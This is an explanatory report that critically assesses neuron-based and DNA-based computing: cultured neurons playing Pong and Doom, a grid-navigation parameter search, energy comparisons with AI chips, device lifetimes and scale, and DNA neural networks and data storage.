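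In a second experiment of 486 sessions, the team varied the feedback. Rallies grew significantly longer when regular pulses followed hits and random pulses followed misses. There was no significant increase when only silence followed a miss, or when the ball bounced back after a miss and play continued. This is good evidence that feedback mattered, although Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the overall pattern of stimulation also differed between the conditions.

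The evidence has other weaknesses. The 239 sessions came from only 20 cultures, and repeated sessions with one culture are not independent tests. The team did not randomise the experiments and knew which condition it was running, although it hid the conditions where possible before the final analysis. Human neurons began significantly worse than the fluid and random-noise controls, so part of their improvement was recovery from a poor start. The cultures did not reliably improve from day to day and seemed to relearn the game in each session.

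Public criticism focused on the paper's language. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter from 30 scientists, challenged the claim that a single layer of neurons had displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, defending "sentience" as a technical term. The original paper had defined it as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, which does not require feelings or awareness. Kagan had already told Scientific American that the neurons showed no signs of consciousness. In the reply, he and his colleagues also accepted that the original paper's introduction had left out earlier work the critics identified.

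The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre that the results were "super cool" but not surprising, because networks of neurons in the brain adapt to input in the same way. For computing, how much the cells can learn and how long they retain what they learn matter much more than the choice of word.

### Pole-balancing and Doom

Software can also help train the tissue. In *Goal-directed learning in cortical organoids* (2026), Ash Robbins and colleagues connected mouse organoids to a simulated cart with a pole hinged on top. The organoids' activity moved the cart, and the goal was to keep the pole upright. The system also delivered rapid training pulses. Most organoids did better when a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error, chose these pulses than when they were chosen at random or not given. The program was in effect learning how to train the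 organoid, so the improvement depended on both the program and the tissue.

A 2026 demonstration with the shooting game Doom is harder to interpret. The developer Sean Cole worked with Cortical Labs to connect a CL1 to the game within days, according to Information Age. Hindustan Times' *Spark notes* says the cells "mastered" Doom. Kagan, then the company's chief scientific officer, said more modestly that they played like a beginner. They could find enemies, turn and shoot, but they died often.

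Software converted the game scene into pulses for the neurons and their spikes into moves. If any of that software was learning during play, it could account for some or all of the improvement. To find out, the team would have to repeat the training without cells or with the software's settings frozen. Neither report mentions such a test or gives a score, so the demonstration is weak evidence that the neurons learned.

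### A search through 1,296 codes

Zhou and colleagues, from Cortical Labs and Honda Research Institute Europe, kept the software fixed within each trial and searched for stimulation settings that helped neurons learn. The neurons had to guide an agent to food in a grid of 36 squares. They received one of three signals. One meant the smell of food was strongest to the left, another meant straight ahead, and the third meant to the right or behind. Activity in three regions of the chip made the agent turn left, move forward or turn right. The input electrodes were in the centre, equally far from all three regions, so the cells had to form the link between signal and action themselves.

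The team combined four minimum and four maximum pulse rates with three options each for current, pulse length and two game-speed settings, making 1,296 combinations. They tested these on 16 cultures, shortlisted 64 combinations, and tried those on 10 more cultures. Twelve combinations consistently beat the controls. The search took more than 4,000 hours of play.

In one part of the second round, the cultures played five episodes of 30 steps with two-minute rests between them. The table shows how often the agent made the move the signal called for; guessing would be right 33% of the time.

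| Group | Episode 1 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring 1% | 39% | 53% |
| Best-scoring 5% | 37% | 44% |
| Best-scoring 10% | 35% | 42% |
| Worst-scoring 1% | 21% | 16% |
| Best 1%, with the three actions reassigned | 32% | 29% |
| Fluid without cells | 7% | 9% |

The fluid control shows that the electronics could not solve the task alone. Reassigning the actions in the recordings removed the average improvement, so the improvement depended on which region was active. However, swapping only left and right preserved about two-thirds of the upward trend, which indicates that the cells had mainly learned when to move forward. This may be because the feedback rule rewarded steps that strengthened the smell, and turning on the spot does not bring the agent closer to food.

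Zhou and colleagues chose the best 1% by their scores in the same experiment, which could create an upward trend without any learning. If each culture's behaviour drifts at random, the highest scores will tend to come from cultures that drifted towards the right moves and the lowest from those that drifted away from them. The table shows this pattern, although real learning under some settings and not others would produce it too. Zhou and colleagues interpret the decline in the worst group as biological adaptation that did not help with the task.

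Their controls do not rule out random drift. The runs without cells used matching settings but were not picked as the best of a large set, and the reassigned actions were tested on recordings already selected because they did well with the original actions. The shortlist is better evidence because the team chose it using one set of cultures and tested it on another. The team did not then retest the final 12 combinations on new cultures. Doing so and counting every result would be a much stronger test.

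### Do neurons need fewer examples?

When DishBrain appeared, Kagan told AFP that machine-learning algorithms need thousands of samples, while a dog can learn a trick in two or three tries (Medical Xpress, 2022). But a dish of neurons lacks a dog's whole brain and lifetime of experience, so whether it also learns from few samples has to be tested on the cultures themselves, as two studies have done.

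Khajehnejad and colleagues compared DishBrain's results with three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms: DQN, A2C and PPO. A culture played about 70 rallies in a 20-minute session, so each algorithm also got 70, and the team repeated this with 150 random starting points. The cultures achieved more hits per rally than the algorithms in the last 15 minutes, and only the cultures improved significantly on that measure. When the algorithms trained for tens of thousands of rallies, all three overtook the cultures.

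The comparison gave the algorithms three kinds of input. One was an image of 1,600 pixels, which takes many examples to learn from. The second was the coordinates of the ball and paddle. The paper says the algorithms received only the change in these numbers between frames, so they could tell how the ball was moving but not where it was. The third imitated DishBrain's eight electrodes by giving the ball's position on the court but not the paddle's. According to the original DishBrain paper, however, the cells received the ball's position relative to the paddle, which almost directly indicates which way to move. An algorithm with the same information might have learned much faster.

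Khajehnejad and colleagues tried many settings for the algorithms and found that the choice made little difference. They also found that an algorithm based on active inference, the theory behind DishBrain's feedback, learned faster than the standard ones. Ordinary chips can therefore narrow the gap with a better learning method.

Zhou and colleagues made a fairer comparison in some respects. They tested about 9,500 settings for a small DQN, compared with 1,296 for the neurons, and compared equally selective groups of top results. With 150 steps each, the neurons scored 18% higher than DQN in a single long episode and 25% higher in five short ones. DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up. With up to 1,000 episodes, it levelled off at about 75% of the maximum score.

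However, DQN is a weak baseline for such a simple task. With three possible signals and three possible actions, a program could store what it needs to learn in a table of nine numbers. In 150 steps, it could try each combination about 16 times. Zhou and colleagues left out table-based methods, saying that they do not capture the learning dynamics of neural networks. That makes sense for comparing two kinds of network, but a test of whether neurons need less data than silicon should include the most data-efficient program available. DQN also used each experience only once, although such programs commonly store experiences and reuse them.

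The result also depends on how experience is counted. At each step, DQN receives a single number and a reward. Under the 12 best combinations, a culture received two to four seconds of pulses per step, followed by feedback that lasted twice as long, so 150 steps took 15 to 30 minutes. In a simulated game, comparing by time favours the algorithm because it can play thousands of episodes while the culture plays a few. The number of steps matters more for a robot, which cannot speed up the physical world. Cortical Labs sees robots and drones as promising uses for its devices.

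Neither study's measure of experience includes the search for good settings. A new task might need another search, and the one for the food task took more than 4,000 hours, while a culture plays 150 steps in less than half an hour. If the same settings worked across many tasks, the search time per task would soon become negligible. Zhou and colleagues found that their settings worked on new cultures, but have not yet shown that the settings work on a new task.

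## Energy, lifetime and scale of neuron-based computers

The main argument for neuron-based computers is that brains need very little power. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and runs on about 20 watts. In *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (2024), Jordan, Kutter and colleagues at FinalSpark, a Swiss company that rents out access to brain organoids, cite these figures as a reason to replace artificial networks with living ones. "Wetware" is a common name for hardware made of living cells. An NVIDIA Rubin chip draws 90 times as much power as a brain, but the comparison means little without an estimate of how many chips it would take to do a brain's work.

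### How much silicon equals a brain

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) draws on consultations with more than 30 experts and compares several ways to estimate the answer. The most influential method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signals. The brain's synapses receive perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second, and modelling the effect of each spike might take 1 to 100 FLOP, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Estimates scaled up from artificial networks that perform some of the visual cortex's functions provide weak evidence that this range is not much too low.

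Landauer's principle suggests an upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. The brain's 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, so if matching the brain takes no more than one FLOP per erased bit, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would be enough. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

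The table shows how much power Rubin chips would need to supply these amounts of compute at their peak 16-bit speed.

| FLOP/s needed to match a brain | Power for Rubin chips | Compared with a 20-watt brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 4.5 watts | About a quarter |
| 10¹⁵ | 450 watts | 22.5 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 45 kilowatts | 2,250 times |
| 10²¹ | 450 megawatts | 22.5 million times |

If the chips ran at 40% of their peak and the total included cooling and networking, silicon would need about 3.5 times as much power. At the low end of the range, the chips and the brain would then use roughly the same power. Using 8-bit numbers would more than cancel that increase. Carlsmith also assumes that memory never slows the calculation, which favours silicon.

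The brain's advantage could therefore be anywhere from nothing to a factor of thousands, and neuroscientists have no agreed way to narrow the range. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* warns that it may be a mistake to assign a FLOP/s figure to a nervous system at all.

### The "million times" claim

Ewelina Kurtys of FinalSpark told the Independent that living neurons are "one million times more energy efficient than silicon" (Cuthbertson, *Are living brain computers the solution to AI's biggest problem?*). The company has based figures of this size on different comparisons. On its website, FinalSpark says that silicon would need 10 megawatts to match the brain, which uses 20 watts, a 500,000-fold difference, and credits the estimate to Kwabena Boahen of Stanford University. In an interview with Electronics For You (2025), the company said that simulating one neuron on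 a digital computer can use up to a million times as much energy as a living neuron does.

NIST, the US government's measurement institute, also calculates by a different method that the brain is exactly a million times as energy-efficient as a computer. It assumes that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁸ operations a second on 20 watts, while the Frontier supercomputer needs 20 megawatts to do the same. But 10¹⁸ is ten times the top of the range that Carlsmith finds plausible, and Frontier is much less efficient than a current AI chip, partly because its rating is for 64-bit numbers. Rubin chips could perform 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 16-bit numbers on 450 kilowatts, which reduces the brain's advantage to a factor of 22,500. If the brain performs the equivalent of only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the factor falls to 22.5.

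Future Medicine's *Cortical Labs* says that simulating a brain would take 14.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 2.7 gigawatts, and that biological computing could be 900 million times more efficient. Nvidia's Rubin chips, running at their peak 16-bit speed, would need 6.6 megawatts to perform that many operations per second, about 1/400 of the power the paper gives.

These figures compare a brain with a digital imitation of one, and imitation is nearly always the harder job. None of them was measured on a working neuron-based computer. A different choice of task can just as easily favour silicon. Someone who takes 30 seconds to multiply two four-digit numbers uses about 600 joules of brain energy, while a chip needs around a trillionth of a joule for the multiplication itself.

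### The power of a whole device

Cortical Labs' CL1 draws about 25 watts, according to The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*. That is slightly more than a human brain uses. Live Science's *New data center will be partially powered by human brain cells* puts the CL1's neuron count at roughly 200,000, while IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) puts it at 800,000. The company's researchers placed 100,000 to 200,000 neurons on each chip in the food-finding experiment, so the lower figure may be closer to normal use.

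Even with 800,000 neurons, the CL1 uses 31 microwatts per neuron. A brain uses about 0.23 nanowatts per neuron, roughly 130,000 times less. With 200,000 neurons, the CL1 uses more than 500,000 times as much power per neuron as a brain.

Very little of this power reaches the cells. If cultured neurons use as much energy as those in a brain, 800,000 of them need about 0.2 milliwatts. The rest runs the electronics and the pumps, heating, gas supply and filters that keep the cells alive. Cortical Labs' founder, Hon Weng Chong, said that each CL1 uses less power than a handheld calculator, according to NDTV's *Startup Builds Data Centres Powered By Human Brain Cells, Not Chips*. That is false for the whole machine, though it may be true of the neurons alone.

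Matching the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 107,000 CL1s, which would draw 2.7 megawatts. They would cost nearly $4 billion at the list price of $35,000 each. TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026) gives a price of $20,000 per unit for units bought as a rack, which would reduce the total to about $2.2 billion. The same power would run about 1,075 Rubin chips, including their cooling and networking. Those chips would cost around $116 million, and their combined peak 16-bit speed of 4.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is 43 times the top of Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing speed needed to match the brain.

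The example assumes that life support grows in step with the number of cells, but it does not have to. A single system that served a much larger culture could use far less power per neuron. The example also understates what matching a brain would require, because a hundred thousand separate dishes lack a brain's structure and have no connections between them. The total also leaves out the laboratories and staff that grow the cells, and the replacement of each culture when it dies.

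The number of neurons in a computer also doesn't measure how much useful work it can do. According to Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *DayOne Moves Biological Computing From Lab to Server Rack in Singapore*, no public benchmark shows a rack of CL1s doing the same commercial AI task as a rack of AI chips while using less electricity.

The food-finding experiment allows a rough comparison on a much simpler task. A culture took 15 to 30 minutes to play 150 steps, so a CL1 drawing 25 watts would use 22,500 to 45,000 joules. DQN, the learning program that the team compared with the neurons, needed at least four times as many steps. If it needed 600 steps and each took a million FLOP, which is a generous estimate, a laptop could do the computation in well under a second, using less than 100 joules. The neurons may have needed fewer examples, but they used hundreds of times as much energy.

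### Melbourne, Singapore and Vevey

Cortical Labs opened what it calls a biological data centre in Melbourne in March 2026. It has 120 CL1s, according to Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells*. At 25 watts each, they draw 3 kilowatts in total, less than two Rubin chips draw. The site runs the company's cloud service, which lets researchers and developers send their own programs to the neurons. Notebookcheck's *CL1 wetware computer plays Doom* gives the price as $300 per unit per week.

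About 40 laboratories, companies and individuals own a CL1 or pay for remote access, and 4,000 people are on a waiting list, according to company figures in Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri*, a Turkish news report from December 2026. These customers are mostly experimenting. For example, a laboratory at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln is testing the CL1 as a reservoir computer.

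The Singapore site is smaller. The National University of Singapore's medical school unveiled a rack of 20 CL1s in August with Cortical Labs and the data centre company DayOne (NUS Medicine, 2026). The school grows the neurons, and its scientists want to use them to study learning, neurological disease and possible drugs. Chong also mentions robots, cybersecurity and fraud detection.

DayOne plans to test the machines in one of its commercial data centres and may install up to 1,000 if the technology works and regulators approve. Even at 800,000 neurons each, 1,000 machines would together hold less than 1% as many neurons as one human brain.

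FinalSpark's service, in the Swiss town of Vevey, uses organoids instead of flat cultures. It has four microelectrode arrays, each with four organoids about half a millimetre wide. Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons* gives the rent as $500 a month, although FinalSpark has let selected academic groups use it for free. Jordan and colleagues list projects on how stimulation changes organoids' activity, whether organoids can store and replay spike patterns, and whether they could serve as low-power environmental sensors. The University of Bristol's Braille study, described in *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, also used this service.

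All three sites therefore sell or support research on neurons. None has announced a customer that uses the cells in place of AI chips for everyday work. Chong told Information Age that biological computing is not meant to replace silicon.

### Short lives and small tissues

Cortical Labs' *Introducing the CL1* says the machine keeps neurons alive for up to six months. Chong has reported cultures that lasted 500 days, but the company has to replace the tubing that carries nutrients and waste every five or six months. A brain-sized collection of 107,000 units would need almost 600 new cultures a day if each lasted six months. On the company's usual schedule, each culture would also need about two months to mature before starting work.

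FinalSpark's organoids at first survived on the electrodes for only a few hours, but better fluid handling has extended this to 100 days in the best cases. Over four years the company replaced the organoids on its arrays more than 250 times, so if all four arrays ran throughout, a set lasted about 23 days on average. Similar organoids can live for years in a gently shaken dish, which suggests that conditions on the array limit their lives more than the cells do. Organoids also need more current to fire as they age, possibly because supporting cells grow around the electrodes.

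Organoids can't grow much larger because they have no working blood vessels. Oxygen and nutrients seep in from the surface, and the cells use them up within a few tenths of a millimetre, so the cells in the middle of a much larger organoid would die. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* describes work on tiny channels that would carry nutrients as blood vessels do. A flat culture avoids the problem, but it needs more chip area for every added neuron.

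### Too few electrodes and too much variation

Adding cells is of little use if the computer cannot exchange signals with them. The CL1 has 59 working electrodes, or one for every 3,400 to 13,600 neurons, depending on which cell count is right. FinalSpark uses eight per organoid. Each electrode picks up only the cells near it, so the activity of more distant cells reaches the computer only if it affects cells near an electrode.

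Each additional electrode produces more data. FinalSpark samples each one 30,000 times a second at 16 bits, or 480 kilobits a second. At that rate, one electrode for each of 800,000 neurons would produce 384 gigabits a second. Software can discard most of this by saving only the moments around each spike, but ordinary chips would still have to search the whole stream for spikes, which would use far more power than the neurons do.

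Two cultures grown in the same way also behave differently. In one FinalSpark experiment, the computer had to try 342 combinations of electrodes and stimulation settings to find those that made an organoid fire reliably. At 15 seconds each, this takes almost an hour and a half. A new organoid may need different settings, and the right ones can change as the tissue ages. Unlike an identical replacement chip in a data centre, a new culture therefore needs its own tests before use.

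### Training that no one can copy

Jordan and colleagues describe the problem of programming neurons with the same equation that applies to an artificial network:

O = T(I, S)

Here I is the input, O is the output, S is the network's parameters, and T is the rule that turns the input into the output. In an artificial network, engineers know T and can set every parameter in S. In living tissue, T is unknown and keeps changing, and nobody can read or set the individual parameters, so there is no file of weights to save. When a culture dies, its replacement must learn from scratch.

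FinalSpark has shown that electrical pulses can leave a trace in an organoid's activity. It measured the average position of the activity 100 times, stimulated one electrode 20 times a second, and measured again. A simple classifier could tell the measurements before stimulation from those after it with 95.5% accuracy, although a gradual drift in the organoid's activity could produce a similar shift. The result amounts to about one bit of stored information, compared with about 10¹² bits in the weights of the large LLaMA model.

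The energy argument for neuron-based computers is also weaker because trained living networks can't be copied. A human brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. Jordan and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took roughly 10 gigawatt-hours, almost 3,000 times as much. But an AI company trains a model once and can run any number of copies. With 3,000 copies in use, the training energy per copy is about the same as for one brain, and with more copies it is lower. Each living network would have to be trained separately, so the energy used to train it couldn't be shared across copies.

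That training might also take longer than the cells live. Thomas Hartung, who works on biological computing at Johns Hopkins University, says in *Biocomputing* (Spichak, 2026) that a system that learns might need several years of training, as people do. No current device keeps its neurons alive that long. Reservoir computing partly avoids the problem because the learned part is software, which is easy to copy. But that software is fitted to one culture's responses and would probably need retraining for the next.

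### Whether larger tissues could feel

Current cultures are very unlikely to be conscious, because they are small, have little of a brain's structure and have no body. Hartung told Spichak that experiments are still far from producing anything that should concern ethicists, although an ethicist attends all his laboratory's meetings to raise problems early. Cortical Labs and FinalSpark also work with bioethicists. The more immediate questions concern the people whose blood or skin cells are turned into neurons, including what they have consented to and who owns the results.

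The changes that would make these computers more useful might also make them more likely to be sentient. Developers want tissues that are larger, live longer, contain more varied cells and receive constant feedback from a simulated or real body. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in something that cannot report its experience. A limit on the number of neurons would be easy to enforce but hard to justify scientifically, because the cerebellum, at the back of the human brain, holds about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious.

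Regulators may still choose a simple limit, such as a cap on the size of each tissue. Many countries long barred researchers from growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, partly because a fixed number of days is easy to check. A size cap would not stop a company from installing more small units, unless the rule also treated linked units as one. But it would keep the company from spreading the power for life support over many more neurons in a single tissue, which is the most obvious way to bring a device's energy use closer to a brain's.

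## Computing with DNA and other molecules

Molecular computing does not need living cells, so there is no tissue to keep alive. Researchers have used reactions between short strands of synthetic DNA to find a route through a small map and to recognise handwritten digits. In the 1990s, DNA computing looked like a rival to supercomputers because vast numbers of strands can react at once. Researchers have since found a more modest use for it in making simple decisions about other molecules.

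### Adleman's experiment

The field began when the computer scientist Leonard Adleman solved a small puzzle with DNA. Adleman (1994), in *Molecular Computation of Solutions to Combinatorial Problems*, looked for a route along one-way roads that starts in one given town, ends in another and visits each of seven towns exactly once. Every town had a random sequence of 20 bases. The strand for a road consisted of the last ten bases of the town it left and the first ten of the town it entered. Adleman then worked in four steps:

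1. He mixed the road strands with "splints", strands that match a whole town and so hold an arriving road and a departing road end to end. An enzyme joined the roads into chains, each of which was a random route.
2. He copied only the chains that began and ended in the right towns.
3. He sorted the chains by length and kept those of 140 bases, which visit seven towns.
4. For each of the five towns in between, he used magnetic beads carrying a matching strand to pull out the chains that contained it, and discarded the rest.

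The chains that survived encoded the answer. The experiment took seven days of laboratory work, although a person can solve the puzzle by looking at the map. Adleman was more interested in the first step, which involved about 10¹⁴ joining reactions. He thought 10²⁰ were plausible with more DNA. He also calculated that one joule could in principle power 2 × 10¹⁹ of these reactions, while the supercomputers of the time performed at most 10⁹ operations per joule.

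Silicon has closed much of that gap. One NVIDIA Rubin chip performs 10²⁰ FLOP in about seven hours at its 16-bit peak, and a FLOP is far more useful than joining two strands. Adleman noted that multiplying two 100-digit numbers with DNA would be daunting.

### Why parallelism runs out

A DNA search needs a separate molecule for every candidate answer. Suppose two roads lead out of each town. A route through n towns then involves n − 1 choices, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible routes. Each route's strand is 20n bases long, and a base weighs about 330 daltons, or 5.5 × 10⁻²² grams. The table shows the mass of DNA needed for one copy of every route.

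| Towns | Routes | DNA needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 0.24 micrograms |
| 70 | 5.9 × 10²⁰ | 450 grams |
| 100 | 6.3 × 10²⁹ | 700,000 tonnes |
| 150 | 7.1 × 10⁴⁴ | a fifth of the Earth's mass |

The number of routes is a problem for ordinary computers too, but a chip can use the same circuits for one route after another. If checking a route took 1,000 operations, 100,000 Rubin chips could check all the routes for 70 towns in under half an hour. A program can also abandon a route as soon as it revisits a town, along with every longer route that starts the same way. Adleman expected better molecular methods to extend the technique, but according to *Nano scale instance-based learning using non-specific hybridization of DNA sequences*, the exponential amounts of DNA frustrated later work of this kind. Researchers turned instead to circuits in which DNA strands carry signals.

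### Strand displacement

The basic operation in these circuits is strand displacement. It starts with two strands bound together, one of them longer, so that a few of its bases, called the toehold, stick out unpaired. An incoming strand that matches the longer one binds to the toehold and then competes for the remaining bases, one at a time, until the original partner comes loose. The released strand can bind to a toehold elsewhere and trigger the next reaction. The process needs no enzyme or outside power because the prepared molecules already store the energy.

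Designers control which strands react by choosing their sequences, and how fast they react by choosing the length of the toehold. Each extra base in the toehold makes the reaction several times faster, up to a limit. A strand's concentration represents a number, so doubling the copies per litre doubles the number.

### One neuron, step by step

An artificial neuron multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. In 2011 Lulu Qian, Erik Winfree and Jehoshua Bruck built DNA neurons that compare this sum with a fixed threshold. Threshold molecules bind a set amount of the DNA strand that represents the sum, and only the excess produces an output. A network of four such neurons could recall four patterns of four bits each.

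Qian and Kevin Cherry, at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), later replaced the fixed threshold with a competition between neurons, in which the largest sum wins. Cherry (2024), in *Molecular Pattern Recognition and Supervised Learning in DNA-based Neural Networks*, explains the design with the letters L and T on a grid of nine squares. Reading the squares row by row, with 1 for black and 0 for white, the weights and a damaged L with its last square missing are

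L weights: 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 1

T weights: 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0

Input: 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 0

The input shares four black squares with L and two with T, so the sums are 4 and 2. The chemistry reaches the same result as follows:

1. **Multiplication.** Each black square in the input is a particular DNA strand. It releases a second strand from every weight molecule that matches it, then comes free and repeats the process until those weight molecules run out. The amount released therefore depends on the concentration of the weight molecule.
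2. **Summation.** Further reactions convert everything released for L into one common strand, and everything released for T into another. The solution now holds four units of the L strand and two of the T strand.
3. **Competition.** A molecule called an annihilator binds one L strand and one T strand together and turns both into waste. After two units of each have disappeared, two units of L remain.
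4. **Restoration.** The remaining L strands release output strands until the output reaches its full level. This reaction is about a hundred times slower than annihilation, because its toeholds are two bases shorter, so the competition is mostly over before it gets going.
5. **Reporting.** The output strand separates a fluorescent dye from a molecule that suppresses it, and the solution glows in the colour assigned to L.

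The separation is imperfect because a few losing strands trigger their own output before an annihilator removes them. The winner is hardest to determine when the competing strands are present in similar amounts.

### Recognising handwritten digits

Cherry and Qian used this design in 2018 to recognise handwritten digits. They reduced images from MNIST, a standard test set, to 100-square grids with exactly 20 black squares, so each image could be represented by 20 strands out of a possible 100. They calculated the weights on an ordinary computer by averaging 100 examples of each digit. The network that distinguished 6s from 7s used 184 kinds of molecule, 104 of them in any one test. It classified all 36 test images correctly, including some that differed from the stored digit in 30 squares.

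A larger network covered the digits 1 to 9. Comparing nine sums in pairs would take 36 kinds of annihilator, so the team sorted the digits into three groups in two different ways and let the groups compete. Each digit belongs to a unique pair of groups, and the scheme needs six kinds of annihilator. The network used 305 kinds of molecule, 225 of them at a time, and classified all 99 test images correctly.

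However, the team had picked those images from the ones they expected to work. They calculated that even with perfect chemistry, the nine-digit network could classify at most 47% of the full set of images, and only about 23% with a comfortable margin. For the network for 6 and 7, the figures were 98% and 90%. The team measured the nine-digit results at least 24 hours after adding the input. Qian told IEEE Spectrum that recognising a pattern took several hours, and that fixing the strands to a scaffold might reduce this to minutes.

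### A network that learns

In 2025 Cherry and Qian published a network that learns its weights from examples in the test tube. According to Caltech, it works in a tiny droplet containing billions of strands of more than a thousand types. The droplet starts with a switched-off "molecular wire" for every possible link between a square of the image and a digit. Each training example combines the strands for one image with a label for the right digit, and together they release activator molecules that switch on the wires from the image's black squares to that digit. Squares that are black in many examples of a digit produce more activator, so their links to that digit have a higher concentration of switched-on wires and therefore larger weights.

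Cherry and Qian (2025) report in *Supervised learning in DNA neural networks* that the same molecules can learn different pairs of digits, each a 100-bit image. Earlier systems were trained on an electronic computer. The new method is much simpler than training an ordinary neural network, because it records how often each pixel appears and does not correct the weights after a wrong answer. Accuracy ranged from 53% to 81% depending on the digit, compared with 50% for guessing.

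Huang and Noh (2025) point out in *DNA Circuits That Learn* that such circuits still work only once, and that longer patterns or more classes increase crosstalk (reactions between the wrong strands) and leakage (output without the right input). Cherry said that the project took seven years, that solving one problem often caused another, and that Cherry and Qian eventually started again with a new design. Single use may be the easier problem to solve, since Qian and Tianqi Song showed in 2025 that heating and cooling can reset DNA networks.

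Another approach uses many weak, reversible bonds between molecules, which could be proteins as well as DNA. In *Backpropagation in Molecular Neural Networks*, Zagitov, Korenkov and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematical model of a mixture of such molecules on an ordinary computer, then searched for DNA sequences with the right binding strengths. The designs classified flowers and handwritten digits with 80% to 95% accuracy, but the team tested them only in simulation.

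### Speed, energy and size compared with silicon

Even simple DNA calculations are slow. *Enzyme-driven triplex structure-based DNA logic circuits* describes a ten-gate circuit that finds the square root of a four-bit number, rounded down. For the slowest inputs, the output took up to 25 minutes to reach half its final level. A chip does the same calculation in a few nanoseconds, several hundred billion times faster.

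The huge number of molecules does not make up for this, because in a DNA neural network most of them are copies. A typical weight in the network for 6 and 7 had a concentration of 5 nanomoles per litre, or about 6 × 10¹¹ identical molecules in a 200-microlitre sample, which together perform one multiplication. If each displacement uses about as much energy as one of Adleman's joining reactions, that multiplication takes 3 × 10⁻⁸ joules, tens of thousands of times as much as on a Rubin chip. The high efficiency Adleman calculated applies only when every molecule does different work.

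Running many samples side by side would not help much either. The nine-digit network has 120 weights, so classifying an image amounts to about 240 FLOP. At five hours per image, matching one Rubin chip would take 3 × 10¹⁷ samples. At 160 microlitres each, they would fill 48 cubic kilometres. Droplets of one nanolitre would reduce this to 300,000 cubic metres, or about 120 Olympic swimming pools, and every droplet would need fresh DNA every five hours.

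Larger networks also need more kinds of molecule, since each weight has its own. A single matrix with 16,000 rows and 16,000 columns, about the size of those in Llama 3, would need 256 million kinds. The largest network that Cherry and Qian have built uses just over a thousand.

### DNA as an archive for training data

Storing data in DNA is a separate technology and closer to commercial use. A machine builds strands whose bases encode the data, and a sequencer of the kind used in medicine reads them back. Adleman put the density at about one bit per cubic nanometre. The text used to train the large LLaMA model, 1.4 trillion tokens, takes up about 5.6 terabytes at four bytes per token. At Adleman's density, it would fit into a cube 36 micrometres wide, narrower than most human hairs. Real systems need extra space for spare copies, error correction and containers.

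Writing the data is the main obstacle to DNA storage. Blocks & Files' *DNA Data Storage* (2026) puts the cost of storing a megabyte in DNA at more than a million times that of a solid-state drive and 2.5 million times that of magnetic tape. If solid-state drives cost $100 per terabyte, LLaMA's training text would cost $560 to store on them and over $560 million in DNA. Retrieving data takes hours or days, so a training run could not read from DNA directly. An AI company might still archive old, rarely needed datasets in DNA, which can last for centuries and is comparatively cheap to copy.

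Companies are trying to lower the cost by writing many DNA strands at once. Atlas Data Storage and the Belgian research centre imec have developed a chip with 128 million writing sites (Embedded Computing Design, *A Co-Development for the AI Age*, 2026). If each site added one base a minute, and each base held the maximum of two bits, one chip would take about four months to write LLaMA's training text. *Silicon chips learn to write DNA* (Sandle, 2026) describes a Harvard chip, at an earlier stage of development, that writes DNA with enzymes.

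The French company Biomemory stores data by assembling ready-made blocks of DNA instead of single bases. It lists AI training sets among the suitable uses and promises to keep data readable for 50 to 150 years (Blocks & Files, *French DNA coming to a datacenter near you soon*, 2026). In October 2026 it was promoting DNA Shield, a product that keeps critical data out of reach of cyberattacks (Cawley, *Biomemory’s DNA Shield stores critical data in synthetic DNA*, 2026).

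Demand for DNA storage is uncertain. Microsoft gave up its work on the technology, and its researcher Richard Black questioned whether extreme density was relevant, according to TechRadar's *Biomemory acquires Catalog to accelerate its DNA data storage roadmap*. The Forrester analyst Brent Ellis told TechTarget that most companies have no use for storage that lasts so long, and that old data can become a liability. These objections are weaker for AI developers, who have reason to keep large collections of text and video, but tape already stores such data at a tiny fraction of the price.

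Living cells can hold data too. In November 2026, McRae reported in *Beatles lyrics encoded in DNA and stored securely in human cells* that researchers had inserted encrypted song lyrics into human kidney cells, which copied the text whenever they divided. The amount of data was tiny compared with an AI training set.

### Decisions inside cells and samples

The case for molecular computers is stronger when the input is already a mixture of molecules. Cherry told IEEE Spectrum that an electronic network can analyse such a mixture only after the information has been captured and converted, for example by sequencing a patient's DNA. A DNA circuit reacts with the molecules directly, and its output can be another molecule, such as one that releases a drug. Waiting an hour for a result is acceptable if the alternative is sending a sample to a laboratory.

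Early versions of such circuits exist. *Pattern recognition in living cells through the lens of machine learning* lists cancer genetic profiles among the patterns that DNA networks have detected. *Breast Tumor Diagnosis Based on Molecular Learning Vector Quantization Neural Networks* tests one such network on breast tumour diagnosis. *DNA Sequential Logic Circuits for Reversible Counters and Dynamic Biomolecular Sensing* uses DNA circuits to image ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, inside living cells.

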